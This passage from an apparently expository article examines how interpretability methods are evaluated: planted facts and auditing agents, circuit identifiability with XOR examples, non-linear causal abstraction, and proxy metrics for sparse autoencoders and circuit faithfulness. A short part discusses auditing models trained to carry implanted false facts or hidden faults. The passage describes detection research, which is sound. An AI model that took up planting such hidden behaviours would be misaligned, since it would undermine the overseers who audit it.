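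The team suggests that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its errors by always making cake-related text more likely. To check this, they computed the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, then replaced the fine-tuned activation's component along that direction with the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models they tested. Predictions on ordinary text improved in two of the three, as one would expect if the trace were overfitting.

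They propose mixing in unrelated text as a remedy. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about the subject weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the broad subject. But mixing also made some models learn the false facts less well. It may not be a complete remedy, since Szablewski and colleagues got inconsistent results with it.

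AuditBench partly answers the objection by varying how its models are trained. Its results are consistent with the objection, since the models trained on documents were the easiest to audit. The models trained on conversations may have been harder partly because their training included an equal number of ordinary conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that even these models may be easier to audit than ones whose faults arise in ordinary training. If so, the lower-bound argument applies here too, and the objection casts more doubt on the tools' successes than on their failures, though the agent may have caused some of those failures.

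### What finding the behaviour is evidence of

Finding a planted fact is evidence that a method's output depends on the network. Casper and colleagues chose every trigger's target label at random, so a person who picks the right trigger much more often than chance must be getting information about this particular classifier. The information is also useful, because an engineer who knows that forks cause a mistake can collect pictures of forks and retrain.

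Identifying a planted trigger still leaves many possible accounts of how the network works. A classifier with a smiley-face trigger might respond to the yellow, the round outline, or the whole face. In all three cases, a generated picture of a smiley face would lead people to the right answer, and the benchmark would give the method the same score. Testing the network on grey faces and yellow squares could distinguish the cases, but we can't predict its responses just from knowing which trigger was planted.

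The AuditBench results make the gap between behaviour and mechanism especially clear, because the most successful tools make no claim about the network's internals. When the autoencoder helped, the agent got a topic from it and then confirmed the behaviour by asking questions. A mislabelled dictionary entry, such as one that also fires on half a dozen unrelated topics, could have given the same hint, and the audit would still have succeeded even though the label was a false claim about the network.

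Editing the activations gives stronger evidence, because a claim about the network's internals then has to predict the effect of the edit. Makelov and colleagues' swapped names and Minder and colleagues' replaced component both pass such tests. These results support the claim that the network uses those directions where the researchers intervened, but they do not establish how earlier layers produce the directions, or whether later layers use them as the names and subjects the researchers had in mind.

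## Whether a network has a single correct explanation

Several explanations might fit the same network equally well. If so, researchers have no known answer for a trained network because no single correct answer exists. Researchers who plant an answer in a network, or compare a dictionary with the pieces on a chessboard, assume instead that one explanation is correct and that the difficulty is finding it.

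Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value of it could have produced the data. The weights of the model with two identical inputs, for example, were not identifiable from its training data, though researchers could read them directly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to explanations in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asking whether the tests that researchers use to accept an explanation always leave exactly one. Researchers already have the weights when they run these tests, but an explanation is a simplified description of the weights, and more than one description may pass.

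### Two routes to the same answer

The XOR task is to determine whether exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. Suppose a network has four hidden units that each output 0 or 1, and it outputs "yes" when u1 − u2 + u3 + u4 is above ½.

| a, b | u1: at least one input is 1 | u2: both are 1 | u3: only a is 1 | u4: only b is 1 | u1 − u2 + u3 + u4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
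| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher runs the usual circuit test by setting u3 and u4 to zero. The total is 1 on the two input pairs where the answer is "yes" and 0 on the others, so the network makes no mistakes. The researcher concludes that the network checks whether at least one input is 1 and then rules out the case where both are. A colleague sets u1 and u2 to zero instead, also gets a perfect score, and concludes that the network looks for "only a" and "only b" separately. The two circuits share no units and describe different procedures. Of the 15 possible sets of one or more units, six pass the test.

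Méloux and colleagues checked every candidate explanation in networks trained on simple logic tasks, which were small enough to make this possible. In one network trained on XOR, 85 circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had about 536 readings, meaning consistent accounts of what its parts compute, for a total of roughly 45,000 combinations of circuit and reading. The researchers also started with candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where their variables might be. They found 159 mappings that passed, across two algorithms.

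Counts like these can overstate the disagreement. In the four-unit network, four of the six sets that pass are smaller passing sets with extra units added. Many readings may also be the same explanation in different terms. For example, u2 can be read as signaling "both" by being 1 or "not both" by being 0, and no experiment can separate these readings because they always predict the same result.

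The two smallest circuits do disagree, but a stricter test explains why both passed. Suppose we leave all four units running on the input (1, 0) and give u1 the value it has on (0, 0), which is 0. The account based on u1 and u2 predicts that the answer will change to "no". The total is 0 − 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, so the answer stays "yes". The other account fails in the same way if we swap u3. Neither is a complete description, because the network uses both routes at once. (InterpBench's strictness loss trains a network not to have spare routes like these.)

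Interventions can also rule out a wrong description of a single circuit. With u3 and u4 switched off, we could describe the final step as "u1 and not u2" or as "u1 differs from u2", and the descriptions agree on all four inputs. They disagree when u1 is 0 and u2 is 1, which no input produces. We can produce this case by running the network on (0, 0) and replacing u2 with its value from (1, 1). The total is then −1 and the answer is "no", so the first description is right.

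A network with four units and four possible inputs is a poor guide to a language model. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, describe recent work by Xi Chen and colleagues, who argue that several structurally different circuits can each support the same task in a large language model. Chen's team looked for these circuits by penalising overlap between solutions. As in the small example, some of them may be parts of a larger mechanism that uses them all. Whether a strict enough set of interventions always rules out all but one explanation depends on how researchers match an explanation to the network.

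### When the map does the work

In the four-unit network, each variable of the explanation corresponds to one unit. Real networks often spread a variable over many units, so researchers need a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, under some such map, it correctly predicts the effects of interventions. In practice, researchers convert a layer's activation into new coordinates, replace one coordinate with its value from another input, and convert the result back. They report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of these replacements after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

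Distributed alignment search, the standard method for finding a map, uses a linear one that amounts to a rotation of the activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when any reversible map is allowed.

For example, suppose a layer stores two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, without changing them. The rest of the network checks whether each number is above ½ and answers "yes" if exactly one is, so XOR is computed only after this layer. A map that replaces a with 1 − a whenever b is above ½, and otherwise changes nothing, is reversible because applying it twice restores the original numbers. After this map, the first coordinate is 1 exactly when a and b differ, on all four inputs. A researcher could therefore claim that the layer has already computed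 XOR and stored the result in that coordinate.

To test the claim, we run the network on (1, 1), where the answer is "no", and replace the first coordinate with its value on (1, 0), which is 1. The second coordinate stays at 1. Converting back turns a into 1 − 1 = 0, so the layer now holds (0, 1), and the network answers "yes", as the claim predicts. The prediction holds for every pair of inputs, so the claim scores 100%. But the map itself computed XOR, and its inverse then produced a state that makes the rest of the network give the desired answer.

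No rotation can do this here. Suppose we start from (0, 0) and replace its coordinate along a direction at angle θ with that of another input. If the other input is (1, 0), the layer ends up at (cos²θ, cos θ · sin θ), and if it is (0, 1), at (cos θ · sin θ, sin²θ). The product cos θ · sin θ is never above ½, so the network answers "yes" in both cases only if cos²θ and sin²θ are both above ½, which is impossible because they add up to 1.

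Sutter and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network, in the sense that researchers usually test, if five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
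- The network does the task correctly.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time and uses the assumptions in the same way as in the small case. Different inputs have different activations, so the map can recover the input and compute the algorithm's variables from it. Some activation leads to each output, so the inverse map can always choose a state that makes the network give the algorithm's answer after a swap. The spare neurons store earlier variables.

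Such a map is in effect a lookup table with a separate entry for every input and every swap, which is why the proof needs so much flexibility. A rotation can't do this because it turns every activation in the same way. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting and point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

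They therefore also trained maps to see how far this holds in practice, using a reversible neural network as the flexible map. One experiment used the indirect object identification task (IOI) on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's single variable records whether the giver in the second part of the sentence is the first or the second person named. Only the two larger models had learned the task, but the flexible map aligned the algorithm with all of the models, and it scored 100% on models with untrained weights. The theorem does not cover the untrained models, because it assumes that the network does the task. An untrained network can't be running an algorithm for finding indirect objects, so a perfect score with such a map is no evidence that a trained network runs it.

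The flexible maps also scored nearly perfectly at every layer of a small network that checks whether x1 = x2 has the same truth value as x3 = x4. Rotations worked much less well at the third layer than at earlier ones, which on its own would suggest that the network had stopped storing the two comparisons by then.

In practice, however, the maps don't always achieve what the theorem says is possible. For the same small network, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that copies x1 into its variable and does everything else in one step. Accuracy stayed at around 50% with every kind of map, probably because even the flexible one was too small. The IOI map also had low accuracy on names missing from its training examples. If the layer contained a variable for the order of the names, a map that found it should work for new names. Requiring explanations to hold for new kinds of input would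 therefore rule out at least some of the empty ones.

### Features and circuits that change with the procedure

Sparse autoencoders raise the same question about features. If they found a network's single correct list of features, repeated training should give the same list, which is why Conjecture's report treated agreement between dictionaries (the learned lists) as a sign of success. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same data with different random starting weights, and in one case only about 30% of the features matched.

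Two autoencoders can agree on few features even if the network has a single true list of them. Suppose a network has 100 features and each autoencoder finds 30 of them at random. A feature in one dictionary then has a 30% chance of appearing in the other, although both dictionaries contain only real features. High agreement is also weak evidence that such a list exists, because two autoencoders can have the same errors.

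Leask and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that autoencoders do not find canonical units, meaning a complete and unique set of features that can't be broken down further. The example with dogs shows why such a set may be hard to define. We called "dog" and "golden retriever" the true features only because we built the example that way. In a trained network, we could not choose between that dictionary and the one with separate entries for golden retrievers and other dogs from the activations alone. We would also need to know which directions the later layers use, and different layers might use different ones.

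Claims about circuits can depend on the procedure in less obvious ways. Sheng and Fu trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. They tested whether an ordinary transformer used the same circuit as a version with 75% of its weights forced to zero. For each network, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the extracted circuit. They then divided the number of heads on both lists by the number of distinct heads across the two lists. The resulting overlap score was 0.666, which is what two lists of ten get if they share eight heads (8/12).

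But many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties in numerical order. If heads 1 to 50 all have the same score in both networks, this rule picks heads 1 to 10 both times, whatever the networks do. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, with the same circuits and scores, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about half a head in common. Groups of connections overlapped by 0.163, compared with 0.155 for groups drawn at random in proportion to their scores. Repeating the extraction on the same network gave an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, but in the sparse network, random sets of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77.

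Sheng and Fu's main comparison is between two networks, so it isn't evidence that one network has several correct circuits. It does show that we can't conclude that two networks work alike from a report that they share a circuit, unless the report includes the rule for ties and a random baseline. Another of their findings doesn't depend on how we compare two lists, because it comes from an experiment on one network. They identified components that appeared in the circuits for combined proofs but not in the circuits for the simple steps that make up those proofs. Removing these components from the sparse network lowered accuracy on the five kinds of combined proof from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, while accuracy on the simple steps stayed at 99.5% or above.

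### Assumptions that bring uniqueness back

Defenders of a single answer can reply that the extra explanations come from lax rules, and that researchers should state their assumptions and reject explanations that violate them. The most common assumption, that networks store variables along directions, allows only linear maps.

The Pythia experiments give some evidence that networks represent variables linearly. During the largest model's training, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy on the task, whereas the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to count this in favour of linear representations but could not formally justify doing so. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that it was doing part of the task. Not all representations are linear, either, since earlier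 work found that language models represent the days of the week on a circle. The dilemma in the title of Sutter and colleagues' paper is that researchers may miss variables the network uses if they allow only linear maps, but may find variables it doesn't use if they allow any map.

Requiring a linear map doesn't always leave a single explanation either. Suppose a layer again stores a and b, but the rest of the network now answers "yes" when a − b is above ½ or below −½. We can rotate the activations so that one coordinate is proportional to a − b and the other to a + b. Swapping the first coordinate always makes the network give the other input's answer, so the claim that this layer already contains XOR passes with a linear map. The claim that the layer only holds a, and that XOR is computed later, also passes when we swap a. These accounts place the XOR step at different points, but both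 follow from a fuller description in which the layer holds both inputs and everything afterwards depends on their difference, so they may be better described as two summaries of one mechanism than as rival mechanisms.

Other assumptions have similar limits. In the dog example, preferring sparse dictionaries gave a single answer, but it was wrong. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't single out one explanation of the four-unit network, because two circuits tie for smallest, with two units each. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* starts from the result of Méloux and colleagues and examines the conditions behind equivalent circuits. These conditions seem the right thing to study, since an assumption helps only if it is true of the network being explained. Researchers can make an assumption true of a model they construct, but checking it on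 a trained network may be about as hard as finding the explanation.

### Accepting any correct answer

A benchmark can also accept any answer from a set instead of requiring a single one. For the four-unit network, a benchmark for sufficient circuits could accept either of the two smallest circuits, while a benchmark for complete circuits could accept only the full set of four units. Some tests already accept multiple answers, such as the editing test that Makelov and colleagues used on GPT-2 small.

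The difficulty is deciding which explanations belong in the set. Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if all of their possible implementations are equivalent. By this principle, "u2 means both" and "u2 means not both" should count as the same answer, because any network that fits one description also fits the other. "At least one but not both" and "only a or only b" should count as different, although both compute XOR, because a network can implement either one without the other. Their method, which they tried on transformers, estimates equivalence from the similarity of models' representations. A benchmark could use a similar method to compare a proposed explanation with the built-in one without listing every acceptable wording.

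Accepting more answers also makes the test easier to pass by luck. In the four-unit network, a method that picked one of the 15 sets of units at random would find a sufficient circuit 40% of the time and one of the two smallest sufficient circuits 13% of the time. A benchmark that accepted all 85 circuits in the XOR network of Méloux and colleagues would need to report how often guessing succeeds.

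Even a compiled network, whose program is known, can have more than one explanation that fits equally well. The frac_prevs program marks each x and averages the marks. But we could also say that the first feed-forward layer marks every token that is not an x, the attention head computes the share of these tokens, and the final answer is 1 minus that share. For the tokens x, a, x, b, the share at the third position is 1/3, which gives the correct answer of 2/3. If we read an activation of 0 as a mark and 1 as no mark, this second program predicts the result of every swap as well as the original does.

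The compiler received the first program, but the second also correctly describes what the weights compute. An agent that proposed the second program would have explained the network correctly, even if a grader comparing it with the original line of code marked it wrong. Building an answer into a network therefore guarantees one correct description but allows others. With a flexible enough map, some of the others might have little to do with the network. The compiled frac_prevs network keeps the tokens and their positions in its residual stream throughout, so such a map would have all the information needed to make unrelated programs fit.

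InterpBench limits this freedom by assigning each variable to a particular component before training, so nobody can search for a convenient map afterwards. Its answer key records only whether swapping a component's activation changes the output, and that has one answer for each component. Gupta and colleagues also set components to zero, which gave different answers for some components. If a benchmark states which intervention defines its key, researchers can use it to mark a circuit as wrong without claiming that the key is the only correct description of the network.

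## Judging methods on trained networks without a known answer

The correct answer is known only when someone constructed the network or planted a fact in it. Many researchers therefore run a method on an ordinary trained network without a known answer, and score the method by what its explanations let people predict, change or do.

### The case for judging by effects

Suppose a network reads short biographies and guesses each person's profession, and most of the doctors in its training data were men. An engineer suspects it relies on gender. She uses an interpretability method to find where the network represents gender, deletes that part of the activations, and tests the network on biographies in which gender and profession are unrelated. If the guesses improve, the explanation was good enough for this purpose.

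The engineer tests the network she cares about, so she doesn't have to argue that a constructed network resembles it. Any explanation that leads to a successful repair passes her test, so she can use it even if several explanations are correct.

Judging methods by their effects also lets researchers compare them with tools that explain nothing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) lists several such comparisons in which sparse autoencoders did worse. Logistic regression classified texts better than classifiers built on an autoencoder's entries, and prompting a language model controlled its output better than steering it with those entries. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind got similar results on a safety-related task in 2025, and announced in the title of its report that it was "deprioritising SAE research". Later that year, researchers there proposed a "pragmatic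 vision" for interpretability, in which researchers choose problems that matter for AI safety, measure progress on tasks that stand in for those problems, and use whichever method does best.

But the engineer learns only about the effect she measured. Her repair could succeed even if she is wrong about what else the deleted part does. If she has no repair to make and wants to know which of two methods is better, she needs a proxy metric, a score that stands in for the quality of explanations in general.

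### MIB's two tracks

Mueller and colleagues built MIB to standardise scores of this kind. The benchmark uses four tasks and four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Two of the tasks, IOI and two-digit arithmetic, are among the most studied. The team chose the other two, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects and school science questions, because few people had studied them, so nobody could have tuned a method to them. Although they regard the tasks in benchmarks with known circuits as "relatively simple, as the circuits are hand-crafted", they included one constructed network because nobody knows the best possible score on a realistic one.

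One track compares circuit-finding methods. Each prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual prompt, and everything outside the proposed circuit takes the activation it would have had on that second prompt. Let m be how far the right answer leads the counterfactual prompt's answer in the network's output scores. The faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where ∅ is the network with every component replaced. For example, suppose "Mary" leads "John" by 4 in the whole network, and "John" leads by 4 when everything is replaced. A circuit in which "Mary" leads by 2 has a faithfulness of (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75.

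Some components push against the right answer. A circuit that leaves them out might give "Mary" a lead of 6, for a faithfulness of 1.25. Researchers had used the word "faithfulness" both for doing the task well and for matching the network, and these goals disagree about whether 1.25 is better than 1. Mueller and colleagues therefore split the score in two:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

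C_k is the circuit a method selects when allowed to keep a share k of the network's edges. A faithfulness of 1.25 raises CPR (the circuit performance ratio) but counts as an error of 0.25 in CMD (the circuit-model distance). The team estimates both areas from ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges.

These areas give little weight to the small circuits that a person might understand. Half of each area comes from circuits with more than 50% of the edges, and only a tenth from circuits with fewer than 10%. A method whose circuits recover nothing at 5% of the edges and everything from 10% upwards would still have a CMD of only about 0.07, compared with about 0.75 for random circuits.

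The other track tests claims about a single variable inside the network. An algorithm that adds digit by digit carries a 1 in "17 + 25" and nothing in "30 + 47". If we give the algorithm the second problem's carry while it works on the first, it answers 32 instead of 42. A researcher who claims that certain directions in the activations hold the carry replaces the values along those directions with the values from the second problem, then checks whether the network also answers 32. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy over many such pairs.

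These are the average scores over the layers of Llama-3.1, in percent:

| What the researcher swaps | Position of the right choice in a multiple-choice question | Carry in two-digit addition | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 77 | 54 | 75 |
| Selected neurons | 66 | 47 | 68 |
| Selected entries of a sparse autoencoder | 58 | 38 | 64 |
| The whole activation | 46 | 35 | 53 |

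Mueller and colleagues were not surprised that distributed alignment search came first, because it learns its directions from the proposed algorithm. The more informative result is that sparse autoencoder entries were no better than raw neurons when the team selected both with the same procedure.

The low scores for the carry are harder to interpret. The network may not carry at all, or it may store the carry in a form that no set of directions captures. Mueller and colleagues consider both explanations possible, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

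High scores can also mislead, because MIB accepts non-linear maps between activations and variables, and Sutter and colleagues showed that a good score with such a map proves little. MIB's private IOI test offers some protection because it uses names and objects absent from the public data, and Sutter and colleagues' flexible map did badly on new names.

### Scores for sparse autoencoders

SAEBench, which Karvonen and others released in 2025, is the standard collection of proxy metrics for sparse autoencoders. Chanin describes the six metrics that are meant to measure overall quality.

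| Test | What the researcher does | What gives a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Picks the k dictionary entries that best separate texts with and without a property, such as being in French, and trains a linear classifier on those entries alone | Accurate classification |
| Sae-probes | The same, with 113 datasets instead of 5 | Accurate classification |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Trains a classifier on biased data, then deletes the N entries most associated with the source of the bias | The classifier recovers the accuracy that the bias cost it |
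| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Trains one classifier for each of several professions, then deletes the N entries that most damage one of them | That classifier suffers much more than the others |
| Automated interpretation | Has a language model describe when an entry fires, and a second one predict new firings from the description | Correct predictions |
| RAVEL | Replaces entries for one city with those for another | The network changes one fact about the city, such as its country, and leaves the others alone |

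SCR is a standard version of the engineer's repair. Suppose the biased classifier is right 60% of the time on balanced data, and one trained on balanced data is right 90% of the time. If deleting ten entries raises the biased classifier to 75%, that closes half the gap, so SCR is 0.5. For TPP, suppose deleting ten entries lowers the "doctor" classifier's accuracy by 20 points and the other classifiers' accuracy by 5 on average. TPP is then the difference, 0.15.

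### Autoencoders with random parts

A score is weak evidence of quality if something that should do badly gets a similar score. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by training deliberately handicapped sparse autoencoders on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In one version, the dictionary's directions kept their random starting values and only the encoder was trained. In another, the encoder's directions stayed random. In the "soft-frozen" version, the dictionary's directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

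The handicapped autoencoders scored about as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts with RAVEL. If these scores were good evidence that an autoencoder had found the network's features, the fully trained ones should have scored much higher.

But "random" doesn't describe the soft-frozen version well, because its cosine limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions and the dictionary has 73,728 entries, so if the starting directions are evenly spread, the one nearest to a given feature has a cosine of about 0.10 with it. Turning that direction 37 degrees towards the feature raises the cosine to about 0.68. That is below the 0.8 the team required to count a feature as found in artificial activations, but far above the 0.10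 expected by chance. The soft-frozen version's success therefore shows that an autoencoder can score well with substantially wrong directions, but not that it can do so with random ones.

Autoencoders with a completely frozen dictionary or encoder did worse than fully trained ones on some tests but not others. With 160 active entries, the fully trained JumpReLU autoencoder explained 0.85 of the variance and the soft-frozen version 0.79. The version with a completely frozen dictionary explained 0.58, and the one with a completely frozen encoder 0.60. On RAVEL, the BatchTopK autoencoder with a frozen dictionary scored between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the fully trained one. On sparse probing with 225 active entries, both scored 0.70.

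An experiment in Chanin's audit suggests why. He took a public autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its dictionary, so that each entry still activated on the same inputs but added a different entry's direction to the reconstruction. He also tested an autoencoder with random weights, tuned to have the usual number of active entries.

| Autoencoder | Sparse probing | Sae-probes | Automated interpretation | SCR | TPP | RAVEL |
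|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.208 | 0.046 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled dictionary | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | −0.002 | 0.004 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 | −0.002 | 0.002 | 0.291 |

Shuffling made no difference to three of the tests because they depend only on when the entries fire, not on the dictionary. An autoencoder can therefore get a perfect score on them even if every direction is wrong. The SCR and RAVEL scores fell sharply, as they should. TPP's score also fell, but the drop is less clear because the original score varied by about 0.029 between runs. The random autoencoder scored 0.744 on sparse probing, which someone who expected random weights to score 0.5 would mistake for modest success.

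Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the autoencoders themselves. They suggest requiring new designs to beat the handicapped versions by a wide margin.

### Checking the scores against known features

SCR and TPP pass the shuffling test but fail others. Chanin trained four autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and scored them repeatedly during training. With N at 50 or more, TPP fell during training in all four. SCR, at its standard setting of N = 10, fell in two. If these scores are right, the autoencoders were getting worse while their reconstructions improved.

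Both experiments work without a known answer, but they can't show whether a score rises with the quality of the features an autoencoder finds. To test this, Chanin used SynthSAEBench, whose artificial activations are sums of 16,384 known directions. He trained 35 autoencoders on it, covering five designs and seven levels of sparsity, and rebuilt the tests with known features in place of human concepts. A sparse-probing question became "is feature 1,347 firing?" Some questions combined two or three features, because an idea such as "the letter L" might cover separate features for the capital and lowercase letter.

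Each autoencoder's dictionary had 4,096 entries, so Chanin assumed that it learned roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. He used the rarer features as a control, since a high score on a feature missing from the dictionary should not indicate quality. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the dictionary's matched mean cosine with the true directions. The settings are k for sparse probing and N for SCR and TPP.

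| Test | Smallest setting | Middle setting | Largest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations (1, 4, 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, control features (10, 100, 500) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Sparse probing tracks the true quality fairly well and can rule out a bad autoencoder, but it can't rank good ones. Nearly all of the autoencoders identified single features with more than 99% accuracy at k = 16, even though their matched cosines ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

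TPP does not correlate with quality at its standard setting of 10, and at every setting its correlation is higher for the control features than for the features it is supposed to test.

SCR looks reasonable when 10 latents are ablated, but at 500 the better autoencoders get lower scores. Even at 10, SCR ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin had constructed that autoencoder with the true directions in its dictionary and the true strengths as its output.

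One possible reason is that SCR always deletes N entries. A perfect dictionary stores the biasing feature in a single entry, so when N is 10, the other nine deletions remove entries that fire along with it, some of which may help identify the profession. If a worse dictionary spreads the feature over ten entries, all ten deletions remove part of it. This would also explain why the correlation falls as N grows.

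### When faithfulness favours the worse circuit

Researchers use faithfulness both to search for circuits and to judge the result, so circuit methods depend on it more than autoencoders depend on any one score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether the more faithful of two circuits of the same size is also the better one.

They ran four circuit-finding methods, 30 times each, on four tasks in small, ordinarily trained language models: indirect object identification (IOI), completing a year later than one in the prompt, completing Python documentation, and predicting an acronym. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by comparing its output probabilities with the whole network's, using KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer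 as the network or, for the year task, a valid answer. A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the more faithful one scores lower on the second measure.

| Method | Pairs misranked | Average agreement lost by following faithfulness, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 15.9% | 1.82 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 24.4% | 1.10 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 13.2% | 1.96 |

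Researchers isolate a circuit by replacing the activations outside it, but the components inside still read those activations. Geng and colleagues call the resulting problem context distortion. Suppose component A computes the answer and multiplies it by a signal from component B, which is 1 on the current prompt and 0.2 on the prompt that supplies the replacements. A circuit that contains A but not B will do badly because A's output is scaled by 0.2 instead of 1, and it may score worse than a cruder circuit that doesn't depend on B. Deleting pixels causes a similar problem for image classifiers.

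To test this explanation, the team selected 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness ranked in the wrong order on both sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged but restored some of the replaced signals to their values in the whole network, trying up to 50 random selections per pair. In 96 pairs, at least one selection made faithfulness rank the better circuit higher on both sets. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections, often a single group, was enough.

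The reversals show that the choice between the circuits depended on the replaced signals. They are weaker evidence that the distortion systematically favours worse circuits, because the team drew all 100 cases from misranked pairs. With 50 attempts per pair, a similar search might also reverse many correct rankings.

The study's measure of agreement is also a proxy. Geng and colleagues compute it by replacing everything outside the circuit with activations from another prompt, so context distortion can affect it too. They acknowledge that a circuit can match the network's answers without containing the real mechanism.

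Agreement and KL divergence can also rank circuits differently for a reason unrelated to distortion. Suppose the network gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45. One circuit gives 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives 0.95 and 0.05. The KL divergence is 0.007 for the first circuit and 0.69 for the second, so the first is far more faithful by that measure. But the first circuit's top answer is "John", so the second agrees better with the network. Most people would probably call the first circuit closer to the network, and some of the misranked pairs may be of this kind. The average losses in the table are also small. With one answer per prompt and three sources of replacement activations, one point is three runs out of 300.

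The evidence from constructed networks is stronger because we know which circuit each network was trained to use, so we don't have to rely on agreement alone to say which circuit is better. Geng and colleagues took ten InterpBench networks, swapped some of each known circuit's components for others, and compared the altered circuits with the originals. The known circuits agreed with their networks at least 97% of the time. When the researchers set everything outside the circuit to zero, the altered circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 72% of the comparisons in one network. Those altered circuits agreed with the network 61 percentage points less often than the known circuit did. When the researchers used activations from other prompts instead of zeros, the altered circuit scored higher in 1% of that network's comparisons, and in no more than about 9% for any network.

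Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, join an image classifier and a proposed circuit into one larger network, then use verification software to prove that the two outputs stay within a fixed distance of each other. The proof covers every input in a region around the chosen images, or every replacement activation that such inputs can produce, so the result doesn't depend on which replacements a researcher samples. It still doesn't identify a mechanism, because different circuits can pass the same test. In their toy example, as in the four-unit XOR network, two circuits with no parts in common both reproduce the output exactly, so both could be proved faithful.

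### What the check inherits

Known-answer models therefore have a second use. Their makers built them to test interpretability methods, but Chanin and Geng and colleagues use them to test the scores that other researchers rely on when they have no known answer. The argument resembles the lower-bound argument for methods. If a score ranks a perfect dictionary below imperfect ones when the correct answer is known, it is hard to trust in other settings.

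People who use the proxies can reply that the check inherits the assumptions of the constructed model. Chanin's own results support them. He repeated the tests on three variants of SynthSAEBench, and at its standard setting SCR had a very different correlation with the matched cosine each time:

| Version of the artificial activations | Correlation of SCR with quality |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.65 |
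| More variable feature strengths | 0.90 |
| Features fire half as often | 0.30 |
| Features fire 1.5 times as often | −0.10 |

Nobody knows how often a language model's features fire, so we can't tell which row applies to it. The conclusion about TPP is even less stable. Chanin also ran a comparison that included the perfect dictionary and some deliberately damaged ones, which makes a high correlation easier to get. In that comparison, TPP's correlation was 0.18 on the standard version but between 0.65 and 0.77 on the three variants. A defender of TPP could argue that it happens to fail on the version Chanin treats as standard.

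Chanin draws the opposite conclusion from the instability. Chanin argues that if a score is useful only when features fire at certain rates, people who can't check those rates shouldn't use it. That seems like good advice, but the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Each of the three variants had only five trained autoencoders, so its correlation can change only in steps of 0.1. A random ordering of five items has a correlation of 0.9 or more about 4% of the time, so some of the spread between 0.90 and −0.10 is probably noise.

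Some scores also can't be checked against known features. Automated interpretation needs features that a person could describe, and RAVEL needs a language model to edit, so neither can run on SynthSAEBench. The only checks for these scores are ones like Korznikov and colleagues' frozen parts and Chanin's shuffled dictionary, which require an autoencoder that everybody agrees is bad. That is much easier to produce than one everybody agrees is good.

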